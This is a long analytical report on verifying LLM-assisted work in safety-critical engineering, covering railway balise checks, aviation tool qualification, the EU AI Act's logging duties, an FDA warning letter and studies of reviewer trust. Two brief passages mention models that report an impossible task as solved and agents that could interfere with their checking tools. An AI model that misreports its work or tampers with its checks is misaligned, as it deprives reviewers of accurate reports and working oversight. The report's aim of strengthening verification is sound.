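Unlike a citation or a confidence score, the balise rule is a check the reviewer can rerun, and it should return the same verdict. The verdict depends on the data, the rule and the solver, so it would be the same whether an LLM or an engineer proposed the position.

The reviewer can also check the result without CLEARSY's solver. The balise rule is short enough to write in a few lines of another programming language, and if that second program gives the same result, a fault in the solver is much less likely to have affected the outcome.

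The check therefore verifies that all balises in a group on the same edge are at least 5 m apart in data set 1. However, a safety reviewer wants to know whether the balises on the railway itself are that far apart, which a check of the file alone cannot establish.

### What an OK verdict leaves open

**The rule may be wrong.** CLEARSY's solver multiplies distances by 100, so the rule has to use 500 for 5 m. Lecomte and Germain report that early drafts of the distance rules contained unscaled values or wrong data types, which the team corrected. A rule with 5 instead of 500 would require a gap of only 5 cm, and data set 2 would pass. A subtler mistake would be to write pos(a) < pos(b) instead of pos(a) ≤ pos(b). The software would then never compare two balises entered at the same position, which is the worst possible violation. Rerunning a wrong rule gives the same wrong result, so somebody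 who knows signalling has to compare the rule with the specification.

**The rule that matters may never have been written.** To measure coverage, the team listed 147 rules from four ETCS specifications and sorted them by whether the system could check them.

| Subject of the rules | Number | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 43 | Yes |
| Content of balise messages | 45 | No, needs fuller decoding of the messages |
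| Behaviour of the train's computer | 30 | No, needs a model of that computer |
| Operating procedures | 19 | No, not in the track data |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | No, other tests cover it |

The team has written 22 of the 43 rules within reach, or 15% of all 147. Its other 60 rules are in-house guidelines and checks on the data's consistency, so comparing its full 82 rules with the 147 would wrongly put coverage above half. The team deserves credit for publishing the lower figure. However, an LLM helped compile the list of 147, and any requirement the LLM overlooked would be missing from that total as well.

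One missing type of rule would check distances across the boundary between two edges. If an edge ends between two balises 2 m apart, the current rule does not compare them. The team plans to add rules for such cases.

The La Milesse error would also have passed the speed rules that Lecomte and Germain name, which check only that speeds are positive. To catch it, an engineer could write a rule that the speed over a set of points must not exceed the limit for that type. The rule would also require the type of points as input, which should come from the plans rather than the typed file.

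**The checker may be faulty.** The Data Solver uses a program called ProB to evaluate the rules, and *Who watches the watchers* (2014) covers how to validate ProB itself. The converter is more likely to be faulty, because Claude helped to write it and nobody has certified it. If it reads the wrong column of the database, the solver will apply the rules correctly but to the wrong numbers. The team's 324 automated tests check that its software can read the rule and data files and write them out again, but they might not reveal a value that was wrong from the beginning.

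**The data may not match the track.** If an operator enters every balise in a group 200 m too far along the line, the distances between them stay the same and the rule still returns OK. Other rules might catch this error, but only if they compare the positions with something outside the file. Somebody eventually has to survey the track or run a train over it. At La Milesse, a test train was due to use the crossing in April 2017 but took another route. According to BEA-TT, none of the reports on that run mentioned the change, so readers could not have known that the test had missed the crossing.

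### How EN 50716 treats the tools

European railway software has to meet EN 50716 (*Railway Applications*, 2023), a standard from CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering. It sorts software tools into three classes by the harm their errors could do. Standards for aviation and road vehicles take a similar approach.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output cannot end up in the final software or data | Text editor |
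| T2 | It could fail to reveal an error but cannot create one in the final product | Test coverage tool |
| T3 | Its output can end up in the final software or data | Compiler |

The Data Solver holds a T2 certificate under EN 50128, the predecessor of EN 50716. T2 fits because a fault in the solver could leave a misplaced balise undetected but could not change its position. EN 50716 requires a justification for each new version of a T2 tool used in safety-related work. The study used version 2.6.0-rc3 of the solver's rule engine, and "rc" usually stands for release candidate, a version still under test. Using such a version is fine for research, but a reviewer of a real project should check that the certificate covers the version in the log.

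An LLM that edits balise positions would fit the definition of T3, since its output ends up in the data. For T3 tools in safety-related work, the standard requires evidence that the output is correct or that other measures detect its errors. One accepted method is to check the output with an independent tool that works on different principles. CENELEC gives the example of a program that checks the output against rules for positioning balises. This supports CLEARSY's approach, but only for errors that the rules cover. A hosted LLM would also make it hard to meet the requirement to justify every new version, since its supplier may update it without notice.

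EN 50716 also lists AI and machine learning as "not recommended" for software at safety integrity levels 1 to 4 (4 is the strictest). A firm can still use them if it explains why in its quality plan. The entry is in a software architecture table, and engineers have disagreed about whether it applies to tools. *Railway Applications* (2026), a page from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes a draft amendment that would clarify that the table does not strictly apply to support tools. The amendment would leave the technical requirements unchanged, so an LLM used as a tool would still need the evidence required for its tool class.

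EN 50716's table on preparing data highly recommends formal proof only at safety integrity levels 3 and 4, and neither of the approved combinations of techniques for those levels includes it. A supplier can therefore follow an approved combination of tests, checklists and reviews without writing any formal rules. Lecomte and Germain write that the standard highly recommends formal methods at every level, which is true for modelling software but not for preparing data.

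### From changed requirements to new tests at DENSO

Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) also tried to check several steps of an engineering process mechanically. For *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, they worked with the car parts maker DENSO on handling customer changes to a long specification. LLMs identify the changes, update a SysML v2 model of the system and write new tests. The team first gave one LLM agent most of the comparison work at once. The agent missed changes and failed to follow instructions, and larger models reduced these problems without eliminating them.

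The team then split the work into small steps with checks between them. DENSO's specifications are confidential, so the experiment compared two public versions of Automotive SPICE, a standard for assessing development processes, each around 150 pages long. For each section of the new version, an LLM listed the matching sections of the old one, and the team compared its list with an answer that engineers had revised.

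Working section by section did much better than handling everything at once. Combining the lists from three small open models raised recall, the share of true matches found, to 0.79. A filter then rejected a suggested section if 30% or more of randomly chosen sections were at least as similar in wording to the new text. This raised precision, the share of remaining suggestions that were right, to 0.87 and lowered recall slightly.

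More than a fifth of the true matches were therefore still missing, and an LLM that never receives the old version of a requirement may report the requirement as new even if it hasn't changed. Another check searches the old version for text reported as new, but as described it covers only the sections the LLM selected, so it would miss text in any other section. The models were well behind the current leaders, and newer ones would probably do better. The experiment measured only section matching, not how many changes the system found.

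The later steps have no success rates at all:

| Link | Mechanical check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| New section to old section | Comparison of wording | Recall 0.79 before the filter, precision 0.87 after it |
| Old and new text to described change | Warnings about overlaps and contradictions | None |
| Described change to updated model | Compilation and static analysis | One recurring error, no rates |
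| Updated model to new tests | None described, but each test variable must correspond to a part of the model | None |

The team illustrated the last two links with a simplified automatic emergency braking system. After each small change, software compiles the model to check its syntax. Static analysis, which examines a model without running it, then looks for faults such as two signals feeding the same input. The recurring error appeared after these checks had passed, when the LLM wrote out the final file. It replaced "::" with a full stop, and the model no longer compiled. Cheng and colleagues now save the last version that passed and return to it if the final file fails. A reviewer should confirm that the saved version contains the latest requirement change, because an older version would also compile.

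Compilation is a much weaker check than the balise rule because it does not test whether a value is right. Suppose a customer now requires emergency braking to work at speeds up to 80 km/h instead of 60, and the LLM reads the new figure as 70. The updated model will still compile, and if the LLM writes the test from the same misreading, the test will pass too. The test can catch the error only if its expected value comes directly from the customer's specification, just as the speed at La Milesse should have been checked against the plan.

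## Aviation: when a tool's output may be relied on

EN 50716 sorts railway tools by the harm their errors could do. Aviation regulators also consider whether anyone checks a tool's output. If nobody does, the firm must show in advance that the tool is reliable. In September 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, applied this reasoning to AI.

### EASA's approach to AI-based tools

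*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a short paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, includes one paragraph on AI-based tools used by approved organisations, such as firms that design or maintain aircraft. A tool may not need qualification if someone has "fully and independently verified" its outputs. If a firm relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

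This is EASA's non-binding view of what the aviation framework should do, and the paper does not define "fully" or "independently". At GKN, an engineer who recalculated every load from the manufacturer's data would satisfy any reasonable reading of both words. Recalculating only a tenth of the loads would not be full verification, and comparing two runs of the same agent would not be independent verification. The subcontractor's check at La Milesse was not independent either, because it relied on the typed file.

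The effort full verification takes depends on the output. Software can compare 1,000 copied values with their source in seconds. A list of a system's hazards is much harder to verify, because the reviewer has to look for hazards the LLM left out, and that may take as long as writing a new list.

Most of the paper is about AI in aviation more generally, including systems that assist aircrew and air traffic controllers. It mentions LLMs once, as a conference topic, and does not mention logs. But it suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, and an audit trail helps answer some of them.

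| EASA's question, shortened | What an audit trail can supply | What else the authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| What should the system not be used for? | The tasks people gave it | Limits that the firm set beforehand |
| Does the validation evidence cover abnormal and edge cases? | Records of the tests | Tests of those cases |
| Is the expected human role realistic? | How long reviewers spent and what they changed | A trial of how many errors they catch |
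| How does the firm detect declining performance? | Model versions and past error counts | Checks that find the errors |

EASA also writes that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, which fits the GKN team's difficulty in staying alert.

### Three criteria and five levels

Aviation had rules for unverified tool output long before LLMs. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification. EASA's software guidance, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), accepts both as one way to comply with its rules. EASA aligned the document as far as practicable with US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance.

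DO-178C assigns software a level based on how serious a failure would be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have minor effects. The standard requires steps such as code reviews and tests. A firm must qualify any tool it uses to eliminate, reduce or automate one of these steps, unless it verifies the tool's output. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the aim of qualification as "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" the tool replaces.

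The tool vendor Rapita Systems summarizes the three criteria that determine how much evidence a tool needs:

1. The tool's output is part of the aircraft software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool could fail to detect an error, and the firm also uses its result to eliminate or reduce other processes.
3. The tool could fail to detect an error, but the firm uses its result only for the step the tool performs.

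The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013), qualifying a tool whose output goes into the aircraft takes about as much effort as developing the aircraft software itself. The developer must specify, design and test the tool, and at TQL-1 the tests must also exercise outside components, such as software libraries. Qualification at TQL-2 and TQL-3 takes roughly as much effort as developing level B and level C software, respectively.

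TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does, some detail of its architecture, and verification that it meets its requirements. At TQL-5, the firm needs no data from the tool's developer. It writes down what it needs the tool to do, tests the installed tool against those needs, and checks whether any known faults limit its use. It must also keep the tool and its records under version control.

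### An LLM that writes flight software

Suppose an LLM writes the level A code for a low-speed warning. The code becomes part of the aircraft software, so criterion 1 applies. To rely on the code without verifying it, the firm has to qualify the LLM at TQL-1.

Current LLMs probably cannot be qualified at TQL-1. A conventional code generator translates a design model into source code. According to Pothon, at TQL-1 its requirements contain every translation rule, and its developer tests whether the generator follows them. An LLM has no such list of rules, because it learned to write code from examples. EASA similarly notes that the behaviour of learned systems in general is hard to describe fully through requirements.

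The firm therefore has to verify the code as if a programmer had written it. Reviewers compare the code with its requirements, the software design and the coding standard, and testers run the finished program.

A qualified tool can do some of this checking even though the LLM is unqualified. Pothon lists what the firm has to consider:

- whether the checks cover every objective that applies to the LLM's output
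- whether the checking tool has the right configuration and setup
- whether a single error could affect both the LLM and the checking tool
- whether the LLM could interfere with the checking tool

An agent that can edit the checking tool's settings could interfere with the tool. If the same LLM writes both the code and the tests, one misreading of a requirement could affect both.

A log would not make up for a missing check. Suppose the requirement is to warn the crew when airspeed is 120 knots or less, but the LLM's code gives the warning only below 120 knots, so the crew gets no warning at exactly 120 knots.

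| Airspeed | Required | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 knots | Warning | Warning |
| 120 knots | Warning | No warning |
| 140 knots | No warning | No warning |

If the firm tests only at 100 and 140 knots, both tests pass. The log can show the requirement, the model version, the code and both results, with every entry correct. The two tests run every line of the comparison and produce both of its outcomes, so a coverage report would show 100%. A test at 120 knots finds the error, and DO-178C calls for tests at such boundary values.

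### An LLM that reviews test results

If engineers write the code and the tests, and an LLM reads the results to find failures, the LLM cannot insert an error into the aircraft software, but it can miss one. If the firm uses the LLM only to replace a person's reading of the results, criterion 3 applies and the tool needs TQL-5. If the firm also cites the LLM's review as a reason to skip some code reviews, criterion 2 applies, and level A or B software requires TQL-4. The stricter level makes sense because DO-178C uses successive checks to catch errors, and the firm would be removing one of them.

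TQL-5 would be hard to meet, even though it requires nothing from the LLM's supplier. The firm would have to state a requirement, such as "flag every result outside its tolerance", and show that the LLM meets it in normal use. An LLM that flags 98% of such results does not meet that requirement. The firm must also address whether the tool is deterministic, which broadly means that the same input gives the same output. TQL-4 would be harder still, because the firm would need much more information about the LLM than most suppliers publish.

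A simpler solution for numerical results is to have the LLM write a short script that compares each result with its limits. The firm can then qualify the script at TQL-5. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), a joint EUROCAE and RTCA group, a tool used to build another tool needs qualification if the tool being built is at TQL-1 to TQL-4 and nobody verifies the first tool's output. The LLM that wrote a TQL-5 script would therefore not need qualification, but the firm would still have to test the script.

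The firm could also have both a person and the LLM read the results. If the person still does the full review, the LLM needs no qualification because it replaces none of that work, and it may catch failures the person missed.

### Why a log does not replace verification or qualification

Verification produces evidence about a particular output, such as the result of the test at 120 knots, while qualification shows how a tool performs in a stated use. A log of the LLM's activity shows that the LLM received 4,000 test results and reported no failures, but not whether the results contained any.

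Records can still support qualification through service history, which is evidence from a tool's past use. Pothon describes a firm that first qualifies a checking tool at TQL-5 and keeps its other checks. If records show that one of those checks never finds an error, the firm can propose dropping it and use the service history to help qualify the tool at TQL-4. To be useful for this purpose, a log would include what the later checks found as well as what the LLM did.

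The firm also has to count the right cases. Suppose an LLM reviewed 3,000 test results, 30 of which were real failures, and flagged all 30. Only those 30 cases are evidence about missed failures. By the formula used for the GKN runs, they support a detection rate of at least about 90%, whereas 3,000 detected failures would support 99.9%. The firm could plant more failures to get better evidence. But when the supplier changes the model, the firm must analyse the change and decide what to verify again, so a hosted LLM that changes without notice is a poor candidate for service history.

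### Road vehicles: the chance of detecting a tool's errors

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, makes the chance of detecting a tool's errors part of the tool's rating. The firm first decides the tool impact. It is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The firm then rates its confidence that it would prevent or detect the tool's errors as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or lower (TD3). Together these ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL):

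| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. A firm can qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool through evidence from past use, an assessment of how the developer built it, tests, or development to a safety standard. ISO 26262 favours the last two methods for the most safety-critical functions.

An LLM that writes vehicle software or requirements has a tool impact of TI2, so its confidence level depends on how likely its errors are to be detected. A firm might argue that a complete provenance trail justifies TD1, because reviewers can trace every statement to its source. If that argument were right, the firm could use the LLM without qualifying it.

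The share of errors that a firm detects is roughly:

share detected = c × d

Here c is the share of outputs that are checked, and d is the share of errors in those outputs that the check finds. Suppose an LLM copies braking parameters into a design, and some of them are wrong. The figures below are invented.

| Arrangement | c | d | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail stored, no check | 0 | n/a | 0% |
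| Engineers compare values with the source in 80% of outputs | 0.8 | 0.95 | 76% |
| Same check, and software blocks any output without a logged check | 1.0 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Software compiles every output and logs the result | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |

The stored trail helps when software uses it to stop outputs that skipped the engineers' check, which raises the detected share from 76% to 95%. It may also raise d, since an engineer who can open the right page quickly has more time to examine it. But the trail detects nothing on its own. The compilation log is just as complete and reveals none of the wrong values, as in the DENSO example.

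A trail alone therefore doesn't justify a better detection rating, but it can help support one. The firm should name the check, show which errors it finds (for example, by planting some), and use the trail to show that the check ran on the delivered version. ISO 26262 gives no percentages for the three detection ratings, so the firm and its assessor have to agree on whether 95% is high enough.

More specific guidance is being developed. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO 22440, a draft standard on AI and functional safety, as having an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The presentation also gives the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for products that contain AI.

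### EASA's AI rules at the end of 2026

EASA has proposed AI rules but not yet adopted them. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists or cooperates with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, but does not appear to have published it.

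According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' copy of EASA's announcement, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the first proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning. It excludes generative AI, including LLMs, which EASA intends to add later.

EASA has gone further in its draft guidance, which adds reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation (*EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*, EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. EASA's announcement does not mention LLMs, but mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay, describes the draft as covering them. Until EASA adopts a final version, an applicant should not treat the draft as approval to use an LLM.

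Rules for AI in aircraft may not cover an LLM used in a design office. Waller's EASA slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list AI-based tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. The paragraph in the Asia-Pacific paper is the clearest public indication so far of what EASA will want from firms that use such tools.

Developers are already building AI tools for certification work. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) describes an LLM framework intended to make certification documents traceable. Ryan reports that Xcert AI, which helps engineers with certification requirements, was one of ten finalists in an EASA competition in September. Conference attendees voted for the winners, so winning would not amount to regulatory approval.

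The FAA does not appear to have published a position on AI-written compliance documents. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance concentrates on the evidence needed for specific uses, with broader standards to follow. For aircraft software, US firms can apply the same DO-178C criteria as European firms. For other compliance documents, an applicant must still show the FAA that the design meets the requirements and how the applicant established this, whichever tool wrote the text.

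### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does require logs, but only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Four of its articles matter most for an audit trail:

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation and quality system records | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
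| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least 6 months |
| 26 | Deployer (the organization using the system) | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least 6 months |

Article 12 requires logs to record events that help people recognize when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. For most systems, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain. It does not require a log to link each statement to a source or to show who checked it. Appendix B, the US nuclear quality rule, is more useful to a safety reviewer here because it requires records to include the results of reviews and tests. Six months is also a very short time to keep logs for an aircraft design, since aircraft often fly for more than 20 years.

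These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments took effect. The new dates are in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

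- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to AI in aircraft, because Annex I lists aviation law in a part that leaves the detailed rules to the sector. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Act's technical requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include the logging duty in Article 12. The retention duties are in a different section of the Act, so the Commission does not have to carry them over into aviation law.

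An LLM that engineers use to draft a stress report is very unlikely to be high-risk. Annex III does not list this use, and the product rules would cover the LLM only if it were a safety component of a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to its introduction, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system intended solely for user assistance or automation does not qualify.

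A tool sold to find dangerous errors in designs is a harder case, since its provider does intend it to reduce risk. But it does not become a component of the aircraft, so it probably also falls outside the logging duties. Aviation law would, however, govern an LLM installed in the cockpit to warn pilots of danger.

Article 50 of the Act also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable way, with an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market before August. The mark can alert a reviewer to AI-generated text that an engineer presented as their own, but it does not identify the sources or show whether anyone checked them.

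An aerospace firm therefore can't count on the AI Act to make its LLM supplier keep the records needed for a safety review. The firm should save the prompts, outputs and check results itself, and its contract with the supplier should require notice of model changes and access to any logs only the supplier holds.

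## Human sign-off: the FDA's warning letter and the engineer's seal

If a firm has not qualified a tool, a person has to check its output, and the audit trail usually records that check as an approval. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan drug maker that had relied on AI-written documents without reviewing them properly. Manufacturing Chemist reported that the letter was believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to cite misuse of AI as a manufacturing deficiency.

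### What the FDA found at Purolea

FDA investigators inspected the factory in October 2025. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), the owner told them that the firm had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each batch. The firm wanted these documents to satisfy FDA rules.

The FDA cited the lack of review as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of the US regulations on drug manufacturing. This rule makes a firm's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It does not mention AI, and it applies equally to a procedure written by a consultant. The letter identifies no error in the AI-written documents, and the firm's failure to review them would have broken the rule even if every document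 had been correct.

Purolea had also distributed drugs without the process validation that a separate rule, 21 CFR 211.100, requires. Process validation is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces drugs that meet their specifications. When the investigators pointed out that it was missing, the owner replied that she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent, in the FDA's words, "never told you it was required".

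Purolea has stopped making drugs, but if it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorized person from its quality unit must review and clear every output or recommendation. The FDA therefore still allows AI drafting, as an attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) also said. The EU's draft Annex 22 takes a similar approach to LLMs in non-critical work.

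AI was only one of Purolea's problems. Investigators saw insects and filth in the factory, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. A firm like this would probably have broken the rules without AI too, so the case is weak evidence about AI drafting at a competent manufacturer, though it is a much better example of what an audit trail can leave out.

### A requirement that the AI never raised

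If Purolea had kept a perfect audit trail, with every prompt, model version and document, a reviewer could have checked each specification and procedure and found them all accurate. But nothing in the trail would have pointed to process validation, because neither the owner nor the agent had brought it up.

The FDA's condition for future use has the same weakness if a firm applies it on its own. A quality unit can approve every output and still miss a requirement that appears in none of them. Someone who knows the regulations would probably notice the omission, but the owner did not know them.

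To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from a list of requirements and check whether the documents meet each one. If ten requirements apply and the documents cover nine of them correctly, a reviewer who starts from the documents will find no errors and miss the tenth requirement. The list must come from somewhere other than the AI's output, such as the regulation itself. The AGN-201M drafting system used NUREG-1537 as its list, so it could mark missing topics.

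An LLM can also notice a problem and leave it out of its report. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) concerns models that notice a task is impossible but report it as solved. The reasoning trace might reveal such an omission, but not a requirement that the model never considered.

### What an engineer's seal means

In the United States and Canada, licensed engineers put a personal seal on drawings and reports to take professional responsibility for them. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered how this responsibility applies to AI in an ethics case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The newsletter PE Matters (2025) announced the case in September 2025.

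The case concerns "Engineer A", an environmental engineer who used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A had never used the drafting software before, and the mentor who used to review the engineer's work had retired.

| | Report | Design documents |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A's review | Thorough, with key facts checked against journal articles | Cursory, with some changes to suit the site |
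| What the client found | Minor problems of grammar and clarity | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations require |

NSPE's ethics board accepted AI as a drafting tool but found fault with both the report and the design. Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left technical citations out of the report. The board was more critical of the design, finding that Engineer A had failed to maintain "responsible charge". NSPE defines this as active engagement in the engineering from conception to completion, a definition that excludes engineers who only review finished drawings.

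On a strict reading, even a very thorough check of a finished AI design would not be enough. The board was less strict about the report and accepted that Engineer A's careful review had kept the report under the engineer's direction and control. For AI-assisted work in general, the board expects engineers to set guidelines and constraints for the solution, then question and understand the result. A log of prompts can help because it shows which constraints the engineer gave the AI and when.

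The board's position on disclosure is inconsistent. In its discussion, the board says the AI's contribution warranted disclosure under the code of ethics. But it formally concludes that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client unless the contract required it, although engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

### What licensing boards require

Licensing boards have more authority than NSPE because they can discipline engineers. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors had already advised that state law does not directly ban AI software. Three documents from 2025 and 2026 give more detail:

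- *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from North Carolina's licensing board
- a position statement by NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, which Idaho's board sent to its engineers with the letter *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026)
- PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador

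| | Duty to disclose AI use | Records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | None stated | Data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool, validation procedures | Board guidelines |
| NCEES | None stated | Methods, data sources, assumptions | Not adopted into Idaho law |
| PEGNL | Yes, if AI materially influences the work | Tool and version, AI's role, validation steps, sources | Ignoring it could lead to discipline |

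All three leave the engineer fully responsible. PEGNL adds that engineers cannot blame software for their results or use it as a defence in disciplinary proceedings, so the Purolea owner's explanation would not excuse an engineer in Newfoundland.

North Carolina's guidelines also require engineers to be able to reproduce the output without AI. That is a sensible test for the pressure vessel, where an engineer can calculate the wall thickness in a minute, but it is harder to apply to a 200-page report. The board presumably means the technical results and not the wording, but it does not say so.

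PEGNL recognizes that engineers usually cannot inspect an LLM's training data or internal logic, so it expects more human review and independent verification. Engineers must also document and assess any sources the LLM retrieves from. PEGNL's complaints committee will consider evidence of the checks made. None of the three documents requires a list of the individual claims the engineer checked, so a note that "the engineer reviewed the report" might satisfy a lenient reader of any of them.

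### What an approval entry proves

If the login is secure and the approval entry includes a hash of the approved file, the entry shows that someone using the engineer's account approved that version, but not what that person read. Engineer A's two reviews would have produced the same entry, although one was thorough and the other failed to notice that safety features were missing.

Even the name and date on a sign-off can be false. *ATTN*, a notice to engineers from Maryland's licensing board, describes complaints about misused seals, including one case in which freelance services sold online used the seals of three engineers. According to the FDA's (2023) warning letter to Cosmobeauti Laboratories, a sunscreen maker, the firm's consultant admitted to working with the letter's addressee to backdate review steps in batch records. Digital signatures and trusted timestamps make both kinds of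 fraud harder, but they cannot reveal a superficial review.

The time spent on a review is a better clue, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that a fast approval of a code change might reflect either confidence or a superficial review. Extreme times are more informative. For example, an engineer who approves a report with 500 cited claims after ten minutes has spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

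A status of "reviewed" may not mean that a person did the review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined proposed code changes on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, and found that most AI-generated changes received no review. AI agents dominated the reviews that took place, and people often took part by steering an agent rather than evaluating the code themselves.

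Professional reviewers describe stricter habits. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. Asked about a change that left some uncertainty, 43.9% said they would block it if AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a human had. These answers are self-reported, and the respondents may work on more carefully managed projects than those on GitHub. The two studies are compatible, but reviewers' good intentions do not show that anyone reviewed a particular change.

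### How citations, explanations and confidence scores affect people

Provenance records are supposed to help reviewers find errors, but they can also make a document look more trustworthy than it is. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

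Some participants received random citations, taken from other people's questions. These lowered trust compared with relevant citations, but the study's regression still estimated trust to be about 0.13 points higher than with no citations. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and the researchers counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as a check. The study measured trust, not whether people noticed errors, so it cannot show that the citations led anyone to accept a wrong answer.

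Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an LLM's answers, some of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources or both. The table shows the results for the questions the LLM got wrong.

| Supplied with the wrong answer | Participants who agreed with it | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
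|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, but people also became more confident, even though most were still wrong. An AI-drafted safety report usually provides both explanations and sources, and that combination did hardly better than a bare answer. One reason may be that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

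The sources in this experiment were also unusually helpful because they were mostly accurate, so anyone who opened them had a good chance of finding that the LLM was wrong. In the AGN-201M draft, by contrast, the passage behind the fuel error may well have mentioned highly enriched uranium, so reading it could have reassured the reviewer that the draft was correct.

Contradictions did more to keep people from accepting wrong answers. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 69.7% of participants agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The size of this effect is uncertain because Kim and colleagues did not plan the contradictions, and only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one. The finding still supports tools that show reviewers where two sections or sources disagree.

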